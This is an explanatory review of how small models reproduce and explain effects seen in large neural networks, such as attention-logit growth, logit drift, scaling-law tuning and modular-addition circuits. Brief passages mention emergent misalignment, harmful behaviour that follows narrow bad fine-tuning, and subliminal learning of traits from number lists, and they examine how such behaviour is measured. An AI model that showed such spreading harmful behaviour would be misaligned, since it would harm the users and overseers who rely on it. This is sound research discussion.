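# Discovering phenomena in large AI models and explaining them in small ones

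## What counts as a small model and what it can be used to explain

Neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets using examples. The largest networks show effects that nobody designed, such as training runs that break down, components that copy earlier text, and harmful behaviour that spreads from a narrow set of bad examples. Researchers have explained several of these effects by recreating them in much smaller networks, which they can retrain hundreds of times or analyse completely.

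Here, a *large model* is a network in which someone first noticed an effect, and whose size and training are typical of networks used in practice. A *small model* has fewer parameters, less training data, or a simpler task or architecture, so that researchers can retrain it many times or analyse it fully. Neither term sets a specific size. One small model discussed later has half a billion parameters, and another has five inputs.

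### How training works

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four parts of any training run: an architecture, which fixes the sequence of calculations; data; a task, expressed as a number that measures how well the network performs; and a learning rule, which changes the network to improve that number. The numbers adjusted during training are called parameters, or weights, and current systems have hundreds of billions of them.

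A language model is trained on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its task is to predict each token from the ones before it. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a very large body of text. For example, C4, a public collection of filtered English web pages, contains 156 billion tokens, and Dolma, a public collection that also includes books, code and academic papers, contains three trillion.

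The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates a single prediction with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the network produces a raw score, or logit, for each candidate: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions have a lower loss. In this example, the loss is 0.82 if the next token was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that".

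The learning rule averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect that loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that experimenters choose before a run begins. If it is too high, the loss can increase rapidly.

Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the same procedure on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Examples placed in a prompt can also improve a model's answers, without changing the weights. This improvement is called in-context learning.

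### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. The vector starts as a stored entry for that token, called its embedding, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs the residual stream. The vector may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Researchers also call the vector at a given layer the hidden state, and its individual entries channels.

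The model alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, work on each token separately: they multiply its vector by a matrix, apply a simple non-linear function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiply by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the layer's neurons. Most current designs include a normalization step before each layer. This step subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the values in a range where training works well. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

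An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the token whose vector the head is updating, the keys determine how well each available token matches that query, and the values hold what the head will pass on. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give the calculation for the token at position *i*, which can draw on itself and on earlier tokens *j* but never on later ones:

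$$\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\underset{j\le i}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values, *d<sub>k</sub>* is the number of entries in a key, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

For example, an attention head might process the last of three tokens, using queries and keys with four entries. The token's query is (2, 0, 2, 0), and the keys of the three tokens are (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The dot products of the query with the keys are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing them by 2, the square root of the number of entries, gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. Softmax turns these into attention weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. If the tokens' values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 1) + 0.245 × (1, 1),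 or (0.910, 0.335). Another matrix maps this output to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream.

Two properties of this calculation matter for the later cases. The weights always sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token is a good match. Elhage and colleagues also stress that queries and keys determine only where the information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what the head moves. Researchers can therefore study these two parts separately.

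### Why large models resist explanation

Anyone who has a network's weights can record every number that passes through it, so Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of explaining it to complexity rather than opacity. Too many parts interact, and how they interact depends on the hyperparameters and on data that nobody has found a simple way to describe.

Scientists usually deal with complexity by making controlled comparisons. In this field, the comparison is called an ablation, which removes or changes one component or one training choice and holds the rest fixed. Each ablation of a training choice needs its own training run. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments already account for more of the cost of developing a model than the final run does. By contrast, they train models of 4 million parameters in under an hour on a single graphics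 processor.

Comparing existing models takes less compute than training new ones, but it rarely isolates the cause of a difference, because released models tend to differ in data, tokenization, architecture and fine-tuning. Outsiders often do not know what the training data contained. Webb and Ramapuram (2026), in *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, avoided this problem by training small models on programs in a miniature language they designed. On completing integer-arithmetic programs, their models reached 100% accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 95%. This result is little evidence of general ability, because their models were trained on the language used in the test. The more useful finding is that GPT-5 brought assumptions from its unknown training into the task, so it is unsuitable for any experiment that depends on knowing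 how the task relates to the training data.

### Ways of making a model smaller

The most obvious way to make a model smaller is to cut the number of parameters, but this also makes it harder to tune, and poor tuning can hide a real regularity. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters under many randomly chosen hyperparameter settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With only 4 settings per model size, the team could not see the smooth fall in loss that normally comes with growing size, but with 256 it fitted an accurate curve. When a researcher fails to find an effect in a small model, the effect may need scale, or the model may just be badly tuned.

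Researchers can also train on fewer tokens. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained by default for 100,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens each. That is about 13 billion tokens, less than half a percent of Dolma. They used ordinary web text from C4, and their networks kept all the usual parts of a transformer.

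Besides using less data, experimenters can use simpler data. A *toy task* is an artificial data source with known rules, built to isolate one effect. Webb and Ramapuram's miniature programming language is close to a toy task, and many toy tasks are much simpler, such as sums with remainders or lists of random numbers. Because the experimenters wrote the rules, they know what the network could have learned from the data.

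The most drastic way to simplify a model is to remove whole kinds of component. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with only attention layers, and at most two of them, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, had 96 layers and alternated attention with feed-forward layers. This simplification made the mathematics tractable enough to write the whole network as a sum of separate paths from input to output. But it also removed the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, as the team acknowledged, so these small models cannot explain anything that happens in those layers. Theorists go further with deep linear networks, which have no non-linear functions and so reduce to a product of matrices. Under suitable assumptions, they can solve the course of training exactly.

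Ziming Liu's February 2026 blog post *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* arranges these options in a grid. In physics, where Liu trained, a toy model simplifies the theory, while the data come from nature. In AI, the experimenter controls both the network and the data, so each can be simple or complex. Liu counts every row below except the last as a toy model. The examples are cases from later sections.

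| Zone | Data | Network | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | simple | simple | superposition in a tiny network with five artificial features |
| 2 | simple | complex | subliminal learning, when a language model acquires a trait from lists of numbers |
| 3 | complex | simple | induction heads in two-layer, attention-only transformers trained on text |
| 4 | complex | complex | a training failure in an image model of 22 billion parameters |

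These examples don't fit the grid perfectly. The language model in Zone 2 was pretrained on ordinary text before it was fine-tuned on lists of numbers, so only its fine-tuning data is simple. Liu also uses Zone 3 differently, fitting a simple network to complex data to learn about the data, for instance whether it has a certain symmetry. The small transformers of Wortsman and colleagues are hard to place because they are simple only in size. Liu acknowledges that both scales are continuous.

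### From an effect to a tested cause

An investigation begins when someone notices an effect in a large model. Researchers define a way to measure the effect so that they can check for it in different networks, then try to reproduce it in a smaller model. If they succeed, they remove ingredients until the effect disappears and propose a cause based on the ones that mattered. Finally, they test whether that cause operates in the large model.

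Wortsman and colleagues followed most of this sequence in one project. Teams had reported that large training runs failed with hyperparameters that had worked for smaller models, but few had the resources to repeat these failures and study them. The group defined a measure of how much the final loss worsens when the learning rate is not at its best value. They reproduced the failures in small transformers by raising the learning rate, and showed that remedies from the large runs also worked in the small models. They then used the trend across small models to predict that a larger one would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and confirmed this by training it.

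The steps differ in what they can prove. Reproducing an effect in a small model establishes that the ingredients kept in the model are sufficient to produce it. The survey *Emergence* (2025) describes toy models across the sciences as ways to find out what is possible and which ingredients suffice. The classic example is the Ising model of magnetism, in which atoms on a grid interact only with their neighbours. This is enough to reproduce the abrupt loss of magnetism that real magnets undergo at a critical temperature. Ablations in the small model can then show which ingredients are necessary, but only in that model. A large network could produce the same outward effect through a different mechanism. Liu treats this as the standard objection to toy models and recommends building intermediate cases between the toy model and the large one. An explanation of the large model remains a conjecture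 until someone tests it there.

Small models can also settle practical questions of design. Lourie and colleagues tested their method on the question of where a transformer's normalization steps should go, which had taken the field years to work out. Their small-scale experiments favoured normalizing before each layer as models grow. This is already common practice, so the result is more a check on the method than a discovery. Frameworks now exist to make such comparisons routine. *Pico* (Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues, 2025) provides software for changing one part of a small language model or its training and observing the result, along with baseline models trained under standard conditions.

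### Large-first and toy-first research

*Large-first research*, such as the work on training failures, starts from an effect seen in large models and looks for it in small ones. *Toy-first research* starts from an effect found in a small model or a toy task and looks for it in large models.

The argument for starting with toy models rests on curiosity and on experiments that need few resources. In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, Liu (2025) complains that researchers drop a toy model once it has given the result they wanted, and urges them to play with it from every angle instead. Liu hopes that many small insights will eventually connect, but does not promise that any one of them will improve a real system.

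Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, see a risk in studying effects that rarely occur outside the laboratory. One example is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. It appears mainly on small algorithmic datasets, and attempts to observe it in its standard form in realistic settings had failed when they wrote. They think researchers should still study such effects, since an odd case can expose a flaw in a general theory of learning, but they object to explaining the odd case for its own sake.

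Many projects fit neither label neatly. Elhage and colleagues chose "to start with the simplest possible models and work our way up", a toy-first plan, and found induction heads in two-layer networks. But they wanted to understand the behaviour of models like GPT-3, whose in-context learning was already well known.

The direction can also change within a single project. Liu describes a student who noticed something odd in a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) trained on a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The student built a toy version with two-dimensional points and a very simple network. The effect appeared there too, but nobody could tell whether it had the same cause, and the measurement that worked on the toy version did not work on the real model. Liu suggested keeping the full-sized network and shrinking the data to ten images, one for each category.

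## Reproducing the training failures of large models at small scale

Liu's student had a measurement that worked on a toy model but not on the real one. Research on training failures went more smoothly because researchers could record the same few numbers in networks of any size. This research started from two failures at Google. The scores inside the attention layers of a large image model kept growing, and the output scores of the language model PaLM drifted.

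### Attention logits that grow

In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) set out to train an image model several times larger than its biggest predecessor, which had 4 billion parameters. A vision transformer's tokens are pieces of an image, in this case squares of 14 by 14 pixels. The model learned to label images from a collection of about 4 billion. Problems appeared in models of around 8 billion parameters, before the team reached full size. At a learning rate of 0.001, the loss fell normally at first, but within 2,000 steps it was rising steadily. The attention logits, which are the scores that go into an attention head's softmax, had passed 50,000.

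A head with such large scores can no longer blend information from several tokens. In the three-token example from the previous section, the scores were 2, 0 and 1, and the attention weights were 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. Suppose that training triples every entry in the query and the keys. Each dot product multiplies query entries by key entries, so the scores grow ninefold, to 18, 0 and 9. The weights become 0.99988, almost exactly zero, and 0.00012, so the head essentially copies the first token's value. It also nearly stops learning where to attend, because a small increase in the first score now raises the first weight at a rate of 0.0001 per unit, down from 0.22.

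The growth can reinforce itself. *QUEST* (2026) explains that tokens with long key vectors receive more attention, and the tokens that lose attention contribute less to the weight updates. Long keys can then lengthen the queries that match them.

Developers of earlier vision transformers had avoided instability by lowering the learning rate as their models grew, from 0.001 to 0.0004. Dehghani and colleagues kept the higher rate and normalized the queries and keys before taking their dot product:

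$$\text{softmax}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\text{LN}(XW^Q)\,\big(\text{LN}(XW^K)\big)^T\right]$$

Here *X* holds the token vectors, *W<sup>Q</sup>* and *W<sup>K</sup>* are the matrices that produce queries and keys, *d* is the number of entries in each query or key, and LN is the same normalization step that most transformers apply before each layer. In the example, LN turns both the query (2, 0, 2, 0) and the tripled query (6, 0, 6, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1). If the head also normalizes the keys, tripling the query leaves the scores at 2, −2 and 0 and the weights at 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117. With four entries, no score can exceed 2 unless the network also learns a factor that rescales the normalized vectors. This remedy, called query-key normalization or QK-norm, stopped the 8-billion-parameter model from diverging.

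### Output logits that drift

The second failure is a drift in the logits, from which the network computes the probability of each possible next token. Google's developers encountered it in PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 100 from every logit in the previous section's four-word example (1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5) would leave every probability unchanged. The loss would not change either, so nothing in ordinary training prevents the logits from drifting together.

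Log *Z* is a convenient measure of the drift. *Z* is the denominator of the softmax, the sum of *e* raised to each logit. Each token's log-probability is its logit minus log *Z*, so the logit and log-probability are equal when log *Z* is zero. In the example, log *Z* is 2.01 before the subtraction and −97.99 after.

The drift is dangerous because computers store numbers with limited precision. Many training runs use a format called bfloat16, which can represent numbers near 100 only in steps of 0.5. The drifted logits for "all" and "the", −98.8 and −99.1, would both round to −99, losing the difference between them. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), the developers' report on a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity, cites the instability of softmax in this format as a reason to control the logits.

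PaLM's developers added a penalty of 0.0001 × (log *Z*)² to the loss, called z-loss. In the example, the penalty would be 0.0004 before the drift and 0.96 after it, which is more than the loss of about 0.8 for predicting "all". According to *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026), the PaLM team reported that keeping log *Z* near zero made training more stable.

### Raising the learning rate instead of the size

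If a lower learning rate protects a large model, a higher one might make a small model fail. Wortsman and colleagues trained each of their small transformers at seven learning rates: 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. These are peak values, which each run reached after a gradual increase called warm-up. To compare models, the team defined learning-rate sensitivity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta\in[a,b]}\big[\min\big(\ell(\mathcal{A}(\eta)),\,\ell_0\big)-\ell^*\big]$$

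In this formula, *η* is the learning rate, 𝒜(*η*) denotes the weights that training at that rate produces, and *ℓ* is their loss on held-out text. The lowest loss at any of the rates is *ℓ*\*, and *ℓ*<sub>0</sub> is the loss before training. The formula averages the gap between each run's loss and *ℓ*\*, counting any loss above *ℓ*<sub>0</sub> as *ℓ*<sub>0</sub>.

The following figures are invented to show the calculation. The team's vocabulary had 32,101 tokens, so a network that gives each token equal probability has a loss of 10.4. This example uses that value as the loss before training.

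| Learning rate | Loss without QK-norm | Shortfall | Loss with QK-norm | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.003 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 12.0, counted as 10.4 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| **Sensitivity (average)** | | **1.69** | | **0.10** |

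Both models do equally well at their best learning rate, so a team that tried only 0.003 would see no difference between them.

In the experiments, small models without QK-norm diverged at high learning rates, and the learning rate at which they diverged fell as the models grew. With QK-norm, a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, which is 300 times the rate at which the vision transformer had failed. QK-norm widened the range of safe learning rates, but larger models were still more sensitive to the learning rate, with or without it. Doubling or halving the number of training steps made little difference, as did using larger batches.

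In the small models, Wortsman and colleagues found that the logits grew because the queries and keys became longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. They suggest that attention logits are the first values to grow too large because they depend on the product of two sets of weights, whereas the other values they tested depend on one. The failure still occurred when they replaced softmax with a function that treats each score separately, so it does not require attention to collapse onto one token.

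The output logits drifted in small models too. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters, trained at a learning rate of 0.1, they became very negative towards the end of training, whereas attention-logit growth occurs early. The drift occurred at every model size when the team trained without weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Z-loss fixed it, and so did weight decay in the larger models. For both failures, the internal signs and the effective remedies matched those of the large runs, which is good though not conclusive evidence that the causes are the same.

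Learning-rate sensitivity can mislead if used alone. A network that learns nothing at any learning rate has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. The measure is also meaningless for evaluating a change that alters what the learning rate does. Wortsman and colleagues advise reading it alongside the full curve of loss against learning rate.

### Predicting a failure before it happens

The team recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer after 2,000 steps, for models of different sizes and at different learning rates. Every run in which this logit exceeded 10,000 later diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve to the logit's growth with model size. At a learning rate of 0.01, none of the existing models had exceeded 10,000, but the curve predicted that the next size, 4.8 billion parameters, would. They trained that model without QK-norm. It diverged, and its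 largest logit was close to the predicted value.

This is a single successful prediction, and the threshold came from the same set of runs as the curve. In a separate test that supports the threshold, the team forced the largest logit in a 10-million-parameter network to chosen values, and performance began to worsen at around 1,000. At 10,000, the network did worse than one with no attention or feed-forward layers, which can predict each token only from the one before it.

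Extrapolation also exposed a problem that was not well documented. AdamW, the most common learning rule for transformers, keeps its updates at a steady size by dividing a running average of each gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant, usually 0.00000001. But the team found that gradients shrink as models and learning rates grow, and at their largest scale the gradients were about as small as the constant. The constant then makes up half of the denominator, which halves the update. Reducing the constant by a factor of ten million improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3.

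### Sudden spikes in the loss

Wortsman and colleagues studied failures in which the loss gradually worsens, and left out sudden spikes, in which it jumps and often recovers. One explanation for spikes is that the learning rate becomes too large for the curvature of the loss. If the loss is ½*λx*² for a single weight *x*, with curvature *λ* and learning rate *η*, each training step multiplies the weight by 1 − *ηλ*. When the curvature is 10, a learning rate of 0.1 brings the weight to its best value, zero, in one step. A learning rate of 0.25 multiplies it by −1.5 at each step, so it alternates between positive and negative values and grows in size. The weight grows this way whenever the learning rate is above 2/*λ*. In real networks, the curvature tends to increase during training until the learning rate exceeds this limit. The loss then spikes, and the weights land in a flatter region where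 training can continue.

The training data can also cause spikes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of OLMo 2, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained on about 4 to 6.6 trillion tokens. Its predecessor had frequent spikes during training, and many of the batches where they occurred contained long repeated sequences. Filtering out these sequences removed many of the spikes but not all. A sequence that caused a spike in a large model might not cause one in a smaller model trained on the same data, so a small-scale test could easily have missed the problem.

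Walsh and colleagues found a way to provoke spikes with little compute, mainly by shortening the warm-up period. Like raising the learning rate, this makes faults appear sooner. They measured the share of values at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000. A different method of setting the initial weights cut this share from 0.40% to 0.03% for the gradients, and the loss no longer spiked.

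### The remedies in recent models

Many developers have since adopted the two remedies. Walsh and colleagues use both in OLMo 2 and cite the small-scale study as a reason for adding z-loss. They found that QK-norm did not help on its own, but did once they also moved the other normalization steps from the inputs of each layer to the outputs. Together, the changes lowered the spike measure for gradients from 0.108% to 0.069%.

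*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes QK-norm as common and names OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that use it. But the paper's experiments suggest that QK-norm does little for a run that is already stable. At 190 million parameters, it lowered the validation loss from 4.19 to 4.10. At 760 million and 1 billion, it made no difference to the loss, and at 7 billion the loss was 2.90 with QK-norm and 2.89 without it.

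QK-norm also has a drawback, because the length of a key helps determine how much attention a token attracts. When Tao and colleagues shuffled key lengths among tokens in trained 190-million-parameter models, the loss rose by 0.188 in the standard model but by only 0.0001 in the one with QK-norm, which had lost a signal that the standard model was using. Their alternative encodes the size of a token's vector without inflating the logits, and it gave a lower loss than either design at every size. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) instead leaves the queries and keys unchanged and sets separate learning rates for the weights that produce them.

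QK-norm does not always end the growth either. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Learned factors that multiply the attention logits grew excessively in longer runs and larger models. Adding QK-norm helped, but the usual version also has learned factors, called gains, whose growth could compound the problem. The released model uses QK-norm without the gains.

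There is less evidence for z-loss in large models. *PLaMo-100B* (2024) describes a Japanese language model that was trained with z-loss because of the small-scale results, but its developers were unsure whether it stabilized training. They kept it partly because faults such as software bugs often changed the z-loss more visibly than other measures. VectraYX-Nano, which has just 42 million parameters, uses both remedies and had no loss spikes in 3,519 steps of pretraining. Without a comparison run, this is little evidence that the remedies were responsible.

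### How poor tuning can hide or invent an effect

Wortsman and colleagues found the failures because they tested learning rates well beyond the usual range. A team that trained a small model only at a sensible rate would probably have seen none of them, and might have concluded that they occur only in large models.

Lourie and colleagues show that the same mistake can hide much more ordinary regularities. They studied the scaling law that relates a model's loss *L* to its number of parameters *p* and training tokens *d*:

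$$L(p,d)=E+\frac{A}{p^{a}}+\frac{B}{d^{b}}$$

*E* is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its data became, and the other constants describe how quickly the rest of the loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) had already warned that finding such laws in small models takes careful tuning and repeated runs. Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning and how many runs it takes. They trained their models on roughly 32 tokens per parameter and chose the batch size, learning rate, weight decay and other hyperparameters at random.

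| Settings tried per model size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | no scaling law visible |
| 16 | too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | law clearly visible, but extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | accurate law |

Good settings are scarce in the smallest models, which helps to explain these results. Only 7.9% of settings there come within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, so four random tries have a 72% chance of missing all of them, and sixteen tries have a 27% chance. At 134 million parameters the share is 28.1%, and four tries are enough to reduce the risk to 27%. Giving every model size the same small number of tries therefore handicaps the smallest models most. Thorough tuning is practical for small models, since one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

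These results seem to conflict with Wortsman and colleagues' finding that larger models are more sensitive to the learning rate, but the two teams measured different things. Wortsman's measure of sensitivity is an average over a fixed range of learning rates, including very high ones, so a few diverging runs dominate it. Lourie and colleagues counted how many settings come close to the best. A larger model could have a wider range of good settings and also fail more severely outside that range. The training also differed, because Wortsman and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens.

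Poor tuning can also create a false difference between two designs, or exaggerate a real one, if one design is harder to tune. Lourie and colleagues faced this risk in their case study on where to place a transformer's normalization steps. The original transformer normalizes after each layer's output joins the residual stream (post-norm), while most later models normalize before each layer (pre-norm). They tried 128 settings per size for pre-norm, but about 512 for post-norm at the two smaller sizes because it was harder to tune. Pre-norm still did better at the sizes they tested. They accept that more tuning might improve the post-norm results, so some of the gap may come from the tuning rather than the design. Still, being easier to tune is itself a good reason to choose pre-norm.

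Even well-tuned small models cannot show which design would perform best at very large sizes. When Lourie and colleagues let each design have its own irreducible error, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm in the extrapolation, far beyond the sizes they had trained, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they assumed a shared value. Small models provide little information about the irreducible error. Scaling laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales. The team trusts its laws over about one order of magnitude in size and advises against choosing a model by its extrapolated final loss.

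They also limit their method to changes in the model, because changing the training data breaks the link between loss and ability. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a similar distinction in the training of models ranging from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The developers set learning rates with a rule fitted across model sizes, but they chose their mix of training data by the scores they predicted for full-sized models rather than by its scores in small experiments. The resulting mix relied heavily on web text.

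## How to tell that a small model shows the same effect as a large one

According to Liu, the usual objection to toy models is that a result may not carry over to a large model, or may carry over for different reasons. Looking for the effect in the large model shows whether it occurs there, but a difference in causes is harder to notice because both models behave as expected.

Researchers can apply the same measurement to the small model and the large one, intervene in both, compare the order of events during training, or compare the internal mechanisms. They can also use the small model to predict a number for the large one, or build a series of models that leads from one to the other. The rest of this section examines these six tests, starting with a case in which two networks give identical answers but seem to reach them differently.

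### Two ways to add on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it answered nearly all the others correctly. The team examined the network's internal workings and found that it represented numbers as angles.

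A clock face does the same thing modulo 12. Five hours after ten o'clock it is three o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is the position of 3. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine: (0.5, −0.866) for 10 and (−0.866, 0.5) for 5. It combines them using two standard identities:

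$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y=-0.433+0.433=0$$

$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y=0.75+0.25=1$$

These are the cosine and sine of 90°. The network then scores each candidate answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum. The score is 1 for the correct answer, 3, and 0.866 for its neighbours, 2 and 4.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the second-best answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct one. The network therefore repeats the calculation on five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adds up the scores. Only the correct answer scores highest on all five. Removing these five patterns reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

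In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained very similar networks to add modulo 59 and described a second method. They call this method "the pizza" and the earlier one "the clock". A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average of the points for 10 and 5 is (−0.183, −0.183), which lies in the direction of 225°, halfway between 150° and 300°. Doubling 225° gives 450°, which is equivalent to 90° and so again leads to 3. For some other pairs that sum to 3, such as 11 and 4, the average lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 45°, and doubling that angle also gives 90°. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle.

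If *w* is the angle between successive numbers, the scores for candidate *c* are:

$$\text{clock}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad \text{pizza}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre. It shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle, and so does the correct answer's lead over its neighbours:

| Sum modulo 12 | Distance from centre | Lead with clock | Lead with pizza |
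|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.966 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| 10 + 5 = 3 | 0.259 | 0.134 | 0.035 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 0 | 0.134 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their average is the centre and the pizza method cannot produce an answer. Pizza networks avoid this problem by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

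The clock method has to multiply numbers that come from the two inputs. Attention can do this because a head multiplies values by weights that depend on the inputs. When Zhong and colleagues replaced these weights with constants, the network used the pizza method, which needs only absolute values. Both versions of the network answered every sum correctly.

### The same measurement

The simplest test is to measure the effect in both models using the same definition, as Wortsman and colleagues did with learning-rate sensitivity. If the results agree, the effect occurs in both models and is about equally strong. But the effect may still have a different cause in each. For example, the clock and pizza networks have identical accuracy on modular addition, though they use different algorithms.

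Accuracy also has a built-in cut-off, because an answer counts as correct however small its lead. A lead of 0.035 counts the same as a lead of 0.134, so accuracy doesn't show the difference between the two networks. Zhong and colleagues used two continuous measures that do show it. The first compares how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs of inputs that are equally far apart with how much it varies among all pairs. A value near zero means that distance explains almost all of the variation, as the pizza formula predicts. The value was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. The second measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The similarity was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

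Cut-offs can also make two models look different. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, study broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Another language model scores each answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. Suppose that a small model and a large one both score below 30 for alignment on 40% of their answers. If half of these answers are incoherent in the small model but only a twentieth are in the large one, the rule gives rates of 20% and 38%. The large model would seem nearly twice as misaligned because more of its low-alignment answers are coherent.

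*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in measurements of internal structure. The researchers copied the activity of a few components from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They defined a circuit's size as the smallest number of components that produced the matching answer more often than a chosen cut-off. Five models with the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2 small, trained the same way from different random starting weights, all needed two attention heads at a cut-off of 90%. At 95%, some needed two and others three. A difference of one head between a small and a large model could therefore mean very little.

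Testing on a limited number of prompts creates more false differences. When the true success rate of the best set of components was half a percentage point below the cut-off, estimates from 100 prompts wrongly put at least one set above it 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the error rate was still 16%. Reporting the underlying success rates, or the results at several cut-offs, would show that most of these differences are false.

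A fixed measurement can mislead even without a cut-off if it suits one case better than the other. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives an example from multiplication modulo a prime. Researchers had analysed multiplication networks with the Fourier transform, which had revealed a handful of circles in addition networks. For multiplication, it showed a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. But multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A version of the transform suited to powers showed a few clean frequencies for multiplication too.

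### The same response to interventions

Interventions show what an effect depends on. Zhong and colleagues took two networks that had seemed identical and left each with only one circle. The pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero for pairs at certain distances, as the formula predicts, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance.

A remedy that works in both models is weaker evidence that they show the same effect. QK-norm prevented divergence in small transformers and in the large vision transformer, but it limits the attention logits no matter what made them grow. Its success is good evidence that large logits caused both failures, but not that the logits grew for the same reason. Intervening on the suspected reason, such as the length of the queries and keys, would be more informative.

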